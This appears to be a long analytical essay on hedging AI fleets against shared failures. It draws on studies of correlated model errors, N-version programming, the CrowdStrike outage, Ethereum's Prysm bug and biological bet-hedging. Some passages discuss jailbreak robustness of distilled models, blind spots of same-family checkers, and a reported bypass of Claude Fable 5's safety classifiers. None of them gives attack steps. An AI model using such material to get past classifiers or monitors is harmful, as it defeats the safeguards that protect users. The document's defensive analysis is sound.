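Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, tried to separate differences in what models write from differences in how they write it. They collected answers from 38 models to 100 open-ended prompts and compressed pairs of answers with a file-compression program. Two texts with similar patterns take up less space when compressed together. They removed the part of this effect that shuffled versions of the same texts could explain, so that length and choice of characters did not count, and used the remainder to measure how differently two models produce text. They measured differences in meaning separately.

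They then checked which pairs of models gave the same wrong answers on ten unrelated benchmarks. With accuracy and meaning held fixed, pairs that differed more in how they produced text shared fewer errors on every benchmark. The average correlation was modest, at −0.216, and about half that when they used better measures of meaning. Differences in meaning did not predict fewer shared errors once differences in how the models produced text were held fixed.

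Tieman and Markou also picked the 200 teams of five models that were most diverse by their measure. Majority votes in these teams gave 11.4 wrong answers per 100 questions, compared with 12.7 in equally capable teams. The diverse teams had only 0.39 fewer questions per 100 that all five members got wrong. So the measure can help people choose among existing models, but the gain is small, and nobody has yet tested it on agents that use tools. Tieman and Markou suspect that today's models are too similar for selection to achieve much more, partly because developers use similar data and may train models on one another's output.

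### Is a hard task a shared failure?

Two models can fail together because some questions are hard. Suppose that every model fails 10 per cent of the time on half of the questions and 50 per cent of the time on the other half, and that their failures are otherwise independent. Each model then fails 30 per cent of the time overall. If all questions were equally hard, two models would fail together on 9 per cent of them, but here they do so on 13 per cent.

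Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, argue that much of the evidence for "monoculture", meaning excessive similarity among models, depends on whether the analyst accounts for some questions being harder than others. They re-examined the two leaderboards from the study by Kim and colleagues with a method from educational testing that estimates each question's difficulty and each model's ability. Much of the apparent correlation disappeared, and some of it became slightly negative.

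The result also depends on which models the analysis includes, because the estimates of difficulty come from the models' own answers. Jo and colleagues trained 57 programs to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. Forty of them were random forests, which combine many decision trees. When they analysed the forests alone, the forests' errors seemed unrelated, because the method attributed every shared mistake to the difficulty of the question. The correlation appeared only when they added other kinds of program. The same thing happened with OpenAI's models on Helm. Jo and colleagues also prove that a sufficiently flexible baseline can account for any pattern of agreement.

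Mistakes in the answer key can also look like shared failures. Fortuna and Bertalanič asked ten models for rough numerical estimates, and on 27 per cent of the questions the models' median answer was more than a thousand times too high or too low. Some of the reference answers were plainly implausible. Excluding these questions lowered the correlation between different models' errors from 0.63 to 0.41.

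Some evidence suggests that difficulty is only part of the explanation. Kohli used disagreement among the 100 human judges as a separate measure of how hard each item was. This measure accounted for 6.8 per cent of the gap between the panel's accuracy and that of nine independent models, or 13.5 per cent with a finer scale. This only partly answers Jo and colleagues, because the items that divide people may not be the ones that language models find hard.

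The choice of baseline matters for the claim that models are more alike than they ought to be, but it matters much less for the chance of losing a fleet, because a task that stops every copy does the same damage whatever the reason. Copies of a single model are the extreme case. Once the task is fixed, their random choices are independent, so even a thousand copies would show no excess correlation against a baseline that accounts for how hard each task is for that model.

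The reason for a joint failure matters when an operator chooses a second variant. If the fast variant fails because of a quirk in its training, a different model of similar ability may well succeed. If it fails because the task is hard for every available model, such a model will probably fail too, and the operator needs a variant that is better at that kind of task or can recognize it and stop safely.

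## Can a slow variant escape the shared failure, and what does it cost?

A slow variant can escape a shared failure if the cause lies in something the two variants do not share. Complete separation is rare. Programs written by different people or different AI systems often fail on the same inputs, and a second model usually shares training data, tools or instructions with the first. Partial separation can still be enough, as in December 2025, when the Ethereum network kept running even though a bug disabled one of the several programs its members use.

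A split makes sense only if the slow variant usually survives what stops the fast one, so the probability c that the slow variant fails when the fast one does must be well below 1. Resistance must also reduce speed, because an operator who has a variant that is both fast and resistant should run only that one.

Suppose a slow copy does 80 per cent as much work as a fast one, and the operator moves a tenth of the fleet's capacity to slow copies. Normal output falls by 2 per cent. In a shared failure, the fleet keeps about 8 per cent of its usual output if the slow copies survive, and nothing if they don't.

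Two equally productive variants can also have different weak points. Running both doesn't lower average output, so it is not bet-hedging in the strict sense, but it guards against total loss. Most of the real examples below are of this kind, so they are better evidence on whether a second variant survives than on how much resistance reduces output.

### Three ways to build a slow variant

The simplest slow variant keeps the same weights and adds checks, such as a filter on incoming text or a second model that reviews each action. It still has every blind spot in those weights. The checks can prevent damage by stopping a harmful action, but a halted copy produces nothing, and checks cannot make the model succeed at a task it always fails.

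The checker may also miss the very flaws that the model tends to make. Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, describes this with a formula based on work from the 1980s on software faults. In each situation, the model has some chance of producing a flaw and the checker has some chance of missing it. The overall chance that a flaw gets through is

(average flaw rate) × (average miss rate) + (covariance of the two rates).

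The covariance is positive if the model errs most often in the situations where the checker misses the largest share of flaws. Suppose 90 per cent of situations are easy, with a flaw rate of 2 per cent and a miss rate of 5 per cent, and the rest are hard, with a flaw rate of 50 per cent and a miss rate of 60 per cent. Multiplying the average flaw rate by the average miss rate gives an estimate that 0.7 per cent of situations end in an undetected flaw. The true figure is 3.1 per cent, more than four times as high.

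Ghanem argues that a checker from the same model family makes this worse, because it tends to rate patterns the model often produces as normal. This is still a hypothesis for systems where related models write, defend and test the same software. An operator could test it by comparing how often the checker misses flaws the model introduced with how often it misses flaws from elsewhere. Tools that don't rely on a learned model, such as code analysers and mathematical proofs, avoid the shared blind spots for the kinds of fault they cover, but they will pass a program that correctly implements a mistaken specification.

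A smaller or older model from the same family as the fast model has different weights, so it can escape a flaw specific to one size or release. But it probably shares much of the training data and many of the training methods, and it may have been trained on the larger model's outputs.

A model from another developer removes more of the common causes. By Ghanem's breakdown, though, models from different vendors still share some public training data and whatever the operator adds, such as instructions, search tools and specifications. They also make many of the same mistakes, as the figures for pairs of models showed. Tieman and Markou take from ecosystem research the principle that diversity has to be judged against a system's function and failure modes. For example, two models that miss different exam questions might still follow the same malicious instruction on a web page.

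| Slow variant | Shared causes that remain | Failures it might escape |
|---|---|---|
| Same weights behind more checks | Weights, training data, developer, usually tools and hosting | Harmful outputs that the checks recognize |
| Smaller or older relative | Much of the training data and methods, developer, usually tools | Flaws specific to one size or release |
| Another developer's model | Public training data, hard tasks, the operator's own tools and instructions | Flaws in one developer's weights, updates or service |

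### Models that learned from the same teacher

Developers often make small models by *distillation*, training a student model on the outputs of a larger teacher. In *Exposing Vulnerability Monoculture Through Systemic Adversarial Robustness* (October 2026), Elmecker-Plakolm, Szpruch and colleagues examined whether students of a common teacher become easier to break together. They estimated how many different attacks it takes to break every model in a group. If one attack breaks all eight models in a group, they share a single weakness, but if it takes eight attacks, the search has found no weakness that any two models share.

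They tested two groups on 100 kinds of harmful request, before and after training every member on outputs of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. They then trained the same models further on outputs of Claude Opus 4.6 and repeated the test. The table gives the average number of attacks needed to break the whole group.

| Group | Original models | After DeepSeek-R1 | After Claude Opus 4.6 as well |
|---|---|---|---|
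| 6 models (five Qwen, one Llama) | 3.26 | 3.07 | 1.73 |
| 8 models from five developers | 5.41 | 4.07 | 3.82 |

Testing models one at a time would have missed much of this change. In a third group of ten small models, training on DeepSeek-R1's outputs reduced individual robustness by 5.3 per cent, while the number of attacks needed to break 85 per cent of the group fell by 15 per cent. A simpler experiment with 20 programs that recognize handwritten digits gave a clearer result. After the programs were trained on labels from a common teacher, breaking the group took substantially fewer attacks, although each program was about as hard to break as before.

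The language-model results are weaker evidence about distillation itself. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues had no comparison group in which each student learned from a different teacher, so they cannot rule out that any extra training of this kind would have a similar effect. A model that answers a harmful request without any attack also lowers the count, and the training may have made this more common. They also did not measure whether attacks on the teacher work on its students, which an operator would most want to know before using a distilled model as a backup for its teacher. Until someone measures this, a distilled version of the fast model is a doubtful choice for a slow variant that has to withstand deliberate attacks.

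### Does training a second model from scratch help?

An operator could also train a new model on the same data. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold, November 2026) proves that the benefit depends on why the first model fails. Another run may avoid a failure that comes from chance events in training, such as the random starting values of the weights, but it will usually have the same gap if the data lack the necessary information.

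Their main example of missing information is a rare group that makes up a fraction p of all cases. A dataset of 1/p examples contains one member of the group on average, but may contain none. With t times as many examples, the chance of having none is (1 − p)^(t/p), or about e^(−t) when p is small. Reducing this chance to 1 per cent takes about 4.6 times the data, and reducing it to 0.01 per cent takes about 9.2 times. Training more models on a dataset without the group doesn't help. Cohen and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, any learning method needs an amount of data that grows at least in proportion to ln(1/γ) to reduce the chance that all the models fail on a particular input to γ.

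Their positive result covers failures that come mostly from chance events in training. Let q be the probability that one trained model is wrong about a given input. Let r be the largest probability that two datasets lead to different answers about it when all the random choices in training stay the same. If q is below one half, then for at least a fraction 1 − √r of datasets, the chance that k models trained on the same data are all wrong is at most

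(2q + √r)^k.

The bound adds the chances of two causes of a wrong answer. At most a fraction 2q of the possible random choices give a wrong answer on most datasets. On a typical dataset, at most a further fraction √r give an answer different from the one they usually give. Each new model draws fresh random choices, so the models' chances of being wrong multiply. With q = 0.05 and r = 0.01, the bound is 4 per cent for two models and 0.8 per cent for three.

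Training methods with a small r need a lot of data. Unless an operator wants this stability for another reason, Cohen and colleagues recommend giving each model a separate part of the data. The chance that k models all fail is then q^k, but each model learns from fewer examples.

They also consider variants built on the same pretrained model, which is how many developers make specialized versions. Suppose one pretrained model in ten has a blind spot that later training cannot repair. Two variants built on the same model will both have the blind spot 10 per cent of the time. If each is built on its own independently pretrained model, both will have it 1 per cent of the time. All of these proofs concern yes-or-no classification with a fixed correct answer, so they apply to language-model agents only by analogy.

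### Independently written programs

Software engineers have tested a similar idea for decades. In *N-version programming*, which Chen and Avizienis proposed in 1978, separate teams write N programs from the same specification, and the system uses the majority answer. If failures were independent, a majority vote among three programs that each fail on one input in 1,000 would fail on about three in a million.

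*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) reports the best-known test of that assumption. Students at two American universities wrote 27 programs that decided from radar data whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. Each program had to pass 200 random tests before Knight and Leveson ran all 27 on a million more.

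Six of the programs never failed, and 23 were right on more than 99.9 per cent of the tests. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, about ten times the roughly 126 expected from their individual failure rates if they failed independently. Eight programs failed at once on two inputs. About half of the faults occurred in more than one program, and every common fault that Knight and Leveson had analysed by then appeared in programs from both universities.

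Some of the shared faults were subtle. Four programmers compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles, which is equivalent in exact arithmetic but not with the limited precision of the task. Knight and Leveson concluded that multiple versions might be less reliable than the theory predicted, not that they were useless. At the time, the Airbus A310 used two programs to control its slats and flaps, and the system disconnected if they disagreed. Swedish railways in the Gothenburg area also used two programs, and turned the signals red when the results differed.

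#### The same experiment with AI programmers

Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with AI systems in place of students, using the same specification and number of tests. They combined five coding agents, 23 models and three programming languages to produce 69 programs. Of these, 48 passed the 200 entry tests, and 27 of those made no errors on the million further inputs.

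The other 21 programs often failed together. There were 429 inputs on which at least two of them failed, compared with 115 expected if their failures had been independent. The number of matching pairs implies that 16 of the 21 failed on exactly the same inputs, even though they were written in three languages and came from more than one agent. Most of the errors involved checking whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. Many programs computed the circle that passes through all three points, but when the points form a long, thin triangle, a much smaller circle can contain them.

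These results give a rough value for c. Suppose the fast variant is one of the 16, and the operator picks the second program at random from the other 47. When an input makes the first program fail, the second also fails at least 32 per cent of the time (15/47). If the two failed independently, the figure would be well under 1 per cent. The second program therefore helps in up to two thirds of these cases, instead of nearly all of them.

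Majority voting also helped on average. Single programs failed on a mean of 387 inputs in a million, and groups of three failed on 131. If the programs had failed independently at the same rates, the groups would have averaged less than one. Ron and colleagues emphasize that 11,844 of the 17,296 possible groups of three made no errors, but 10,296 of those 11,844 contained at least two flawless programs, which are enough to win any vote. Of the 7,000 groups with fewer than two flawless programs, only 22 per cent made no errors.

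Choosing the best source of programs would have worked just as well. None of the 11 programs from OpenAI's Codex that passed the entry tests made an error, so an operator who knew this in advance could have run one of them without a vote. But all 48 programs made no errors in the first 200 tests, so the operator would have needed a much longer test to tell them apart.

#### A wider set of problems

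*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models on 224 programming problems, so its results depend less on a single specification. Voting among three programs from the same model gave 27 per cent of the improvement that independent failures would have allowed. Mixing models raised this to 44 per cent. Changing the programming language helped less, and changing the instructions made little difference.

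Failures overlapped more on extreme inputs, such as the largest permitted numbers, than on ordinary ones. This is a bad sign for a hedge, because the slow variant has to work when conditions are unusual. Failures that looked different could also have a common origin. For one problem, 34 faulty programs failed in 16 different patterns, but most contained the same mistake, which was to ignore how values were arranged on a grid.

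The stronger models in this study had more distinctive failures, but Kim and colleagues found that accurate models made more similar mistakes on multiple-choice questions. We therefore can't assume that the two best models will always be the most alike, or the least. Nogueira and colleagues did not test the largest models of the time, which might behave differently.

No mixture beat the best single model. The best pair, GPT-OSS with GPT-4.1-mini, reached a reliability of 0.97, while GPT-OSS alone scored 0.98. This supports the advice to run only the best variant when the concern is ordinary errors. But the experiment did not include an event that disables GPT-OSS. A fleet that ran only this model would lose everything in such an event. A split fleet would avoid total loss if any variant kept working, whereas a vote requires a majority of the programs to be right.

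### What resistance costs

Building several versions used to be the main expense. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) says that N independent programs traditionally cost around N times as much as one, and that language models have made writing programs much cheaper. Running three models of similar size that all answer every request and vote still takes about three times as much computation as running one. A split fleet avoids this because it sends each request to only one variant.

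Extra checks use computation too, and they delay answers and block some harmless requests. Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers are separate models that screen a chatbot's inputs and outputs for dangerous content. In early 2025, Anthropic reported that one version added 23.7 per cent to the computation and made the chatbot refuse an extra 0.38 per cent of ordinary requests. With the same hardware, a variant behind these checks would do about 80 per cent as much work, ignoring any delay. Moving a tenth of the fleet behind them would reduce normal output by about 2 per cent, and moving the whole fleet would reduce it by about 20 per cent.

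The drawbacks of this safeguard have shrunk. In January 2026, Anthropic described a version that runs a light check on every exchange and sends only suspicious ones to a check that uses more computation. This version refused 0.05 per cent of ordinary requests and used a fortieth of the computation of a simpler new design that screened every exchange in full.

The less the checks slow a copy down, the weaker the case for splitting the fleet. If the slowdown is almost zero, the operator can put every copy behind the checks, which is the conservative form of bet-hedging. But all copies then share the checks, and a fault in them can stop the whole fleet.

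### When the safeguard itself fails

On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty update to the software that protects its customers' Windows computers. The computers crashed, and many needed repair by hand before they could start again. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but by Microsoft's estimate it had already affected 8.5 million machines.

Customers could already keep some of their computers one or two versions behind the latest release of CrowdStrike's software. These computers were a form of slow variant, since they got improvements later but avoided faults in the newest version. This did not help in July 2024, because the fault was in a file of data for detecting new threats, and CrowdStrike sent such files to all these versions at once. The older versions received the same faulty file despite their many other differences from the newest.

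CrowdStrike afterwards began to release these files in stages and gave customers more control over when to install them. If a first stage had covered 1 per cent of the affected machines, and staff had noticed the crashes in time, the fault would have hit about 85,000 computers instead of 8.5 million. However, staging makes the remaining computers wait longer for protection against new threats. An AI operator can stage new weights, instructions or filters in the same way, with few drawbacks beyond the delay. But staging only helps against faults that come with an update and show up before the next stage. It doesn't protect against an old flaw that a new kind of input exposes everywhere at once.

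### Ethereum's several clients

Ethereum is a public blockchain in which participants called *validators* propose blocks of transactions and vote on them. A validator can use any of several client programs, which different teams wrote to follow the same rules. A block becomes final only when validators with two thirds of the total stake vote for it.

Ethereum upgraded its rules on 3 December 2025 in a change called Fusaka. A few hours later, nearly all computers running the client Prysm received votes that referred to old blocks, and ran out of resources recomputing past states of the network. According to Coinlive, the Prysm team reported 248 missed blocks out of 1,344, or 18.5 per cent, over a period that works out at about four and a half hours. Validators lost about 382 ether, Ethereum's currency, in rewards.

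*How the MEV Supply Chain Reacts to Circuit Breakers* (Data Always, 2025) confirmed that the network still finalized blocks throughout. Participation in voting fell to about 75 per cent, roughly eight percentage points above the two-thirds needed to finalize blocks. Prysm's share of validators was 22.7 per cent before the incident, according to TodayOnChain's *Ethereum sees 25% validation drop post-Fusaka as Prysm bug nears finality loss*. If its share had been above a third, the same bug would have stopped blocks from becoming final.

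The other clients avoided the bug but not all of its effects. *Post Fusaka issues summary* reports that blocks took much longer to arrive during the incident and that the chain often split into short-lived branches. Failed copies in an AI fleet could also slow the survivors, for instance by leaving them with all the work.

This is good evidence that separately written programs can prevent total loss in a real system. It is weaker evidence for splitting a fleet into fast and slow variants, because Ethereum's clients do the same job at much the same speed and none of them is a specially hardened backup. Prysm's failure also came from a fault in one team's code, the kind of fault that independent development is best at keeping out of other clients. A mistake in the common rules could have affected every client.

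The protection also depends on how many validators use each client, which no single operator controls. In a comment on Flashbots' *A Consensus Layer Client Diversity Snapshot*, a reader put the client Lighthouse at 69 per cent of usage at one relay, a service that passes blocks to validators. The reader also noted that few validators had switched clients after the Prysm failure. The 69 per cent figure covers only part of the network and includes validators that use several clients. If Lighthouse had that share of the whole network, a similar bug in it could leave fewer than a third of validators voting, and no new blocks would become final until the bug was fixed.

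## Where does a fleet differ from a biological population?

Three differences weaken the case for splitting a fleet. An operator can restart failed copies from stored weights, the copies' output usually adds up over time instead of multiplying, and monitoring may give enough warning to react. Two other differences strengthen the case. The operator can set each variant's share exactly, and attackers have a reason to target the most common variant.

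### A restart brings back the fault

A living population that loses its last member is gone for good, but an operator who loses every running copy can start new ones from the stored weights. In the theory, the long-term growth rate treats losing everything as infinitely bad, because the logarithm of zero is minus infinity. If the operator can restart the fleet, the loss is finite and consists of the work missed while the fleet is down, plus any lasting harm.

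But the new copies have the same weights, and therefore the same flaw. If the trigger is still there, they will fail again. The length of the outage depends on how long it takes to fix the flaw or remove the trigger, which can be much longer than it takes to load the weights.

The withdrawal of two Claude models in June 2026 is an example. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. They share one underlying model, but Fable 5 has stronger safeguards against misuse. On 12 June the US government barred foreign nationals from using either, after learning that researchers at Amazon had found a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the order arrived at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time. The company couldn't check users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for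 everyone. Willison (2026), who ran a script to see when his access would end, lost it at 9:59 p.m.

Fable 5 came back on 1 July, 19 days later, although Anthropic had the weights all along. Anthropic disputed in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that the flaw was serious, since several weaker models could find the same software vulnerabilities. It still trained a new screening classifier, which blocks the reported technique in more than 99 per cent of cases. The classifier also flags more harmless requests during routine coding, so the repair made the model slightly less useful.

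Some losses are permanent even if the weights survive. A government might never lift its order, customers might leave for good, and a fleet that drives cars might injure people before it stops. A slow variant can help with the first two by serving customers while the fast one is stopped, but it can't undo damage the fast one has already done. The June order left Anthropic's other models available, and in *The AI in Your Practice Can Vanish by Government Order*, the law firm Steptoe advised readers not to let anything critical depend on a single model. However, an order against the whole company would have stopped all its models.

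### Output usually adds up

The numbers in the earlier growth example, where 80 per cent of periods were good, can also represent units of work. A fast copy then completes 4 units in a good period and none in a bad one, and a slow copy completes 1 in either. The operator replaces every failed copy before the next period, so the fleet starts each period at full size.

An all-fast fleet averages 3.2 units per copy. The mix with 73.3 per cent fast copies, which was best for long-term growth, averages 2.61 units, or 18 per cent less.

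The all-fast fleet is also very likely to finish ahead of the mix. It produces 0.8 units more in each good period and 0.27 units less in each bad one, so the mix wins only if more than three quarters of the periods are bad. Over ten periods, the chance of this is about 1 in 13,000. If only output matters, the best slow share here is zero. Only the harm from a total loss could justify including any slow variants.

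Many fleets are closer to this case than to a growing population, because hardware limits their size. When Anthropic launched Fable 5, it expected very high demand and planned to remove the model from its subscription plans after two weeks, then restore it when it had enough computing capacity. Anthropic could not run more copies than its capacity allowed, however well the existing ones worked.

Deployment does compound when this period's output determines the size of next period's fleet. This happens at a young company that can buy hardware only with its revenue. It also happens at a service whose users recruit other users, if each failure drives away a fixed fraction of them.

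Even then, money outside the fleet can provide part of the hedge that the slow variant provides. Suppose the fleet is a share s of the operator's capital, the rest is cash that keeps its value, and f is the fast share of the fleet. In the growth example, the operator's total capital multiplies by 1 + 3sf in a good period and by 1 − sf in a bad one. These are the earlier formulas with sf in place of f, so growth is fastest when sf = 0.733. If the fleet makes up less than 73.3 per cent of the operator's capital, an all-fast fleet is therefore best, because the cash is already enough of a hedge. This assumes that the operator can rebuild the fleet from cash after each failure, and cash cannot keep a service running during an outage.

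### Samuelson's objection to maximizing growth

An operator whose fleet does compound may still have no reason to maximize Λ. In the growth example, an all-fast population averages about 113,000 times its starting size after ten periods, compared with about 15,000 times for the best mix. An operator who cared only about the average would choose the all-fast population despite its nearly nine in ten chance of extinction, and would do so for any number of periods.

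The economist Paul Samuelson made this point against investors who followed Kelly's rule. In *The “Fallacy” of Maximizing the Geometric Mean in Long Sequences of Investing*, a reprint of a 1971 paper, Samuelson (2011) criticized the belief that in the long run the rule also maximizes *expected utility*, the average over all outcomes of how much the investor values each one. The growth-maximizing strategy is almost certain to end up ahead eventually, but some investors may care more about its rare failures, and others about another strategy's rare huge successes. *The Backward Art of Investing Money* restates the conclusion that the rule suits only people who value wealth by its logarithm, for whom each doubling is worth the same.

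Ziemba (2016), in *A response to Professor Paul A. Samuelson's objections to Kelly capital growth*, accepts Samuelson's mathematics but still defends the Kelly rule as useful. He agrees that no rule can be best for every investor, and that a Kelly investor can lose heavily however long and favourable the sequence of bets. He ran one simulation 1,000 times, in which gamblers started with 1,000 and made 700 bets, each with an average profit of 14 per cent of the stake.

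| | Kelly bets | Half the Kelly bets |
|---|---|---|
| Median final wealth | 17,269 | 8,043 |
| Ended with more than 100 times their initial wealth | 16.6% | 0.1% |
| Ended no richer than they began | 13.0% | 4.6% |
| Lowest final wealth | 18 | 145 |

Ziemba also cites the economist Harry Markowitz, who thought it reasonable to say that the Kelly investor does better "in the long run", because after some point that investor stays ahead forever. Markowitz added that this does not tell a person with a finite life what to do. *On the Extensive Number of Plays to Achieve Superior Performance* points out that the wait can also be very long when the risks are large.

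Biologists have a stronger reply, which is that natural selection does not need a utility function, because lineages that outgrow their rivals become common whether or not anyone values the result. This is why Tal and Tran judge strategies by contests between lineages. An operator in a race for market share might reason the same way. Any other operator has to decide how bad each kind of loss would be, and cannot work that out from a formula for population growth.

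### The operator sets the shares

An operator can assign copies to variants instead of leaving their types to chance. This prevents the slow type from disappearing by bad luck or losing out to faster rivals, as it can in small living populations. In the growth example, a fixed split of seven fast and three slow copies gives a long-run growth factor of 1.94, almost the same as the 1.95 from the ideal split.

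The operator can also restore the split immediately after a failure, while a living population has to wait for survivors to reproduce and switch. The operator can also change the shares as the risk changes. In the growth example, the best fast share equals the chance of a good period minus a third of the chance of a bad one. If the risk is 5 per cent in half of the periods and 35 per cent in the other half, perhaps those just after an update, the average is still 20 per cent. But an operator who knows which periods are riskier can make 93 per cent of the fleet fast in the safer periods and 53 per cent in the riskier ones, which raises the growth factor from 1.95 to 2.10.

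Control over the shares strengthens the case for a split if the operator keeps using it. With a 2 per cent risk of a shared failure per year, there is an 82 per cent chance of going ten years without one. During those years, the slow variant adds to the operator's bills with no visible benefit. A rival who runs only fast copies can charge less, which puts a careful operator under the same kind of competitive pressure as a population of hedgers. Unlike an organism, though, an operator can commit in advance, for example by promising customers a minimum share of slow copies in a contract.

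### Reacting instead of betting

Organisms hedge partly because they often cannot tell what is coming. *Evolution of Stress Response in the Face of Unreliable Environmental Signals* reports that when warnings usually come but are unreliable, selection can favour a compromise in which individuals sense a warning but respond only some of the time.

Sensors also use resources, as Kussell and Leibler's comparison showed, and even one that used none would be useless if current conditions did not help predict future ones. *Phenotypic diversity and population growth in fluctuating environment* (2009) proves this for populations whose successive environments are independent. In its example with two environments, the best strategy depends on how likely conditions are to change from one generation to the next. If the chance is 2/7 or less, every newborn should have the type that suits current conditions.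 If it is 1/2, the next environment is independent of the current one, and a population does just as well without the sensor.

An operator is often better placed than a biological population, because the first few failures can serve as a warning for the rest of the fleet. The operator can then keep the slow variant on standby, using little or no computing capacity until it is needed. But switching to it takes time.

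A roundworm larva faces a similar choice at the end of its first stage. It can commit to growing up, or take a slower route and decide later whether to grow up or become a *dauer*, a hardy form that survives for months without food. The slower route takes 3 to 7 hours longer. In *A Model of the Effect of Uncertainty on the C elegans L2/L2d*, Avery (2014) estimates that a larva has a 4.2 per cent chance of dying or permanently stopping its development in each hour, so the delay alone reduces its prospects by 12 to 26 per cent.

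Avery's simplest model shows when flexibility is worth this drawback. Good and bad conditions are equally likely. Growing up is worth 2 in good conditions and nothing in bad ones, while becoming a dauer is worth 1 in either. A larva that can wait and choose gets 1.5 on average, and one that has committed to growing up gets 1. After allowing for the risk of dying on the way, the flexible route is worth 0.76 and the committed one 0.68. If the larva were certain of good conditions, the committed route would be better. Similarly, a standby variant is most valuable to an operator who doesn't know what conditions to expect.

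An operator with good monitoring needs a smaller hedge. If an alarm in the growth example catches nine in ten bad periods early enough to move everything to the slow type, with no false alarms, only 2 per cent of periods bring an unexpected disaster. The best slow share then falls from 26.7 to 3.3 per cent, and the growth factor rises from 1.95 to 2.78. The best share is still above zero because an all-fast population would be wiped out the first time the alarm missed a bad period.

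#### Claude Fable 5 responds to a signal

Fable 5 may look like part of a split fleet, since a weaker model handles some of its work. Classifiers flag requests about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, and attempts to copy the model's abilities by training another model on its answers. Flagged requests go to Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic reported at launch that this happened in fewer than 5 per cent of sessions. Fable 5.2 works the same way, except that flagged biology requests go to Claude Opus 5, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*.

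This is a form of plasticity because it responds to a signal. The aim is to prevent misuse, and the weaker model is suitable because it can do less harm. Anthropic does not describe this as a way to keep a fixed share of work on the weaker model in case Fable 5 fails.

The arrangement also shows that a signal with too many false alarms makes the fast model less useful. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reported that independent testers could not fully evaluate Fable 5, because it refused some prompts or passed them to Opus 4.8. On one programming benchmark, the fallback rate was 100 per cent. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* explains that the company later retrained the biology classifier to let more harmless requests through.

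A missed signal can be worse. The technique the Amazon researchers reported got past the classifiers, and the government's order then took Fable 5 offline altogether. Opus 4.8 was already running and stayed available. In effect, it served as a slow variant, because its availability did not depend on anyone detecting the problem first.

### Attackers choose their target

An attacker who can break only one variant in a fleet has a reason to choose the one that does most of the work, whereas a drought doesn't depend on which plant is most common. If the chance of an attack on a variant rises with its share of the work, splitting the fleet can reduce the average loss as well as the risk of total loss.

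If two variants are equally easy to attack and each has a 20 per cent chance of a shock whatever its share of the fleet, the fleet loses 20 per cent of its capacity on average, however the operator divides it. If the chance is instead 20 per cent multiplied by the variant's share, a uniform fleet still loses 20 per cent on average, but a divided fleet loses less. With a 90–10 split, the two risks are 18 and 2 per cent, and the average loss is 0.9 × 18 + 0.1 × 2 = 16.4 per cent. With an equal split, it is 10 per cent. Splitting has this benefit even when the fleet's output is just the sum of its variants' outputs, though the operator still has to weigh it against the slow variant's lower productivity.

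The calculation assumes that each variant requires a separate attack. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues tested how different variants must be for this to hold, using three groups of programs that recognize handwritten digits. Programs in the first group differed only in their random starting weights. The second group also varied in training, and the third in internal design as well. When attacks were weak, an attacker needed substantially more of them against the third group than against the other two, and still needed more as the attacks grew stronger. These programs are much simpler than language models, but the result suggests that retraining the same design may not be enough to stop an attacker.

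An attacker who wants to steal data that every copy can read needs to breach only one variant, so a second variant gives the attacker another chance. If each variant has an independent 10 per cent risk of a breach, the risk that at least one is breached is 19 per cent. A split can therefore make data easier to steal, even though it helps to keep the service running.

Failures may also spread from agent to agent, through messages or shared files. The bet-hedging models above leave this out, although disease spreads through living populations this way too. If a failed copy would pass the fault to R others in an all-fast fleet, it would pass the fault to only R × f others in a fleet where the fast share is f and slow copies are immune. The fault dies out if R × f is below 1. A fast share of 73.3 per cent is low enough when R is 1.3, but the share has to be below 20 per cent when R is 5. Slow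 copies that can catch the fault give no such protection, so the operator also has to limit what the two variants exchange.

### How good is the comparison with crops?

Critics of relying on a single algorithm often compare it to planting a single crop, which one disease can destroy. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026), the philosopher Brian Hedden and the computer scientist Manish Raghavan say they think the comparison proves too little. They examine it mainly for hiring, where critics fear that a candidate rejected by one firm's algorithm will be rejected everywhere.

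Their first reply is that the number of jobs is fixed. If every firm ranks candidates the same way, only one firm can hire the favourite, and the others must move down the list. The same number of people end up without a job as when each firm has its own algorithm, though not necessarily the same people.

Their second reply is that a uniform system can have the accuracy benefits of variety if it combines several algorithms. Several independent algorithms contain more information than one, so a variety of them tends to choose better candidates than a single algorithm of similar quality. But a designer can combine them into one *ensemble*, for example by averaging their scores, and give that to every firm. Hedden and Raghavan simulated 1,000 candidates whose true quality the algorithms could estimate only roughly. The shared ensemble chose slightly better candidates than separate algorithms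 did, and a single ordinary algorithm did worse by a wider margin.

For a fleet, this would mean sending every task to both variants and combining their answers. In the growth example, a task takes a quarter of a period on a fast copy and a whole period on a slow one. Doing both takes 1.25 periods in total, so the fleet completes 0.8 tasks per copy per period, compared with 1 if every copy were slow. The operator could save capacity by calling the slow variant only when the fast one seems to have failed, but the ensemble would then depend on detecting failures again. The whole fleet would also share the part that combines the answers, so a fault in it could stop everything.

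The reply about jobs does not apply to a fleet. It relies on somebody else getting the job when a firm rejects a candidate, whereas no other copy has to succeed when one copy fails at a task. Hedden and Raghavan acknowledge that their argument depends on this feature of hiring, and they give film awards as a counterexample, since every jury could choose the same actor. They also acknowledge that real algorithms make correlated errors and that building an ensemble may be impractical.

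Hedden and Raghavan add that market forces limit the damage in hiring, because a firm can profit from information that its rivals lack. This incentive works well for everyday accuracy, which brings a benefit with every hire, but it is much weaker for protection against a rare shared failure, because that protection may bring no benefit for years. A fleet therefore resembles a field of identical crops more closely than hiring does when the danger is losing everything at once. Hedden and Raghavan note that similar analogies hold in computer security.

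## When is a split worth its cost?

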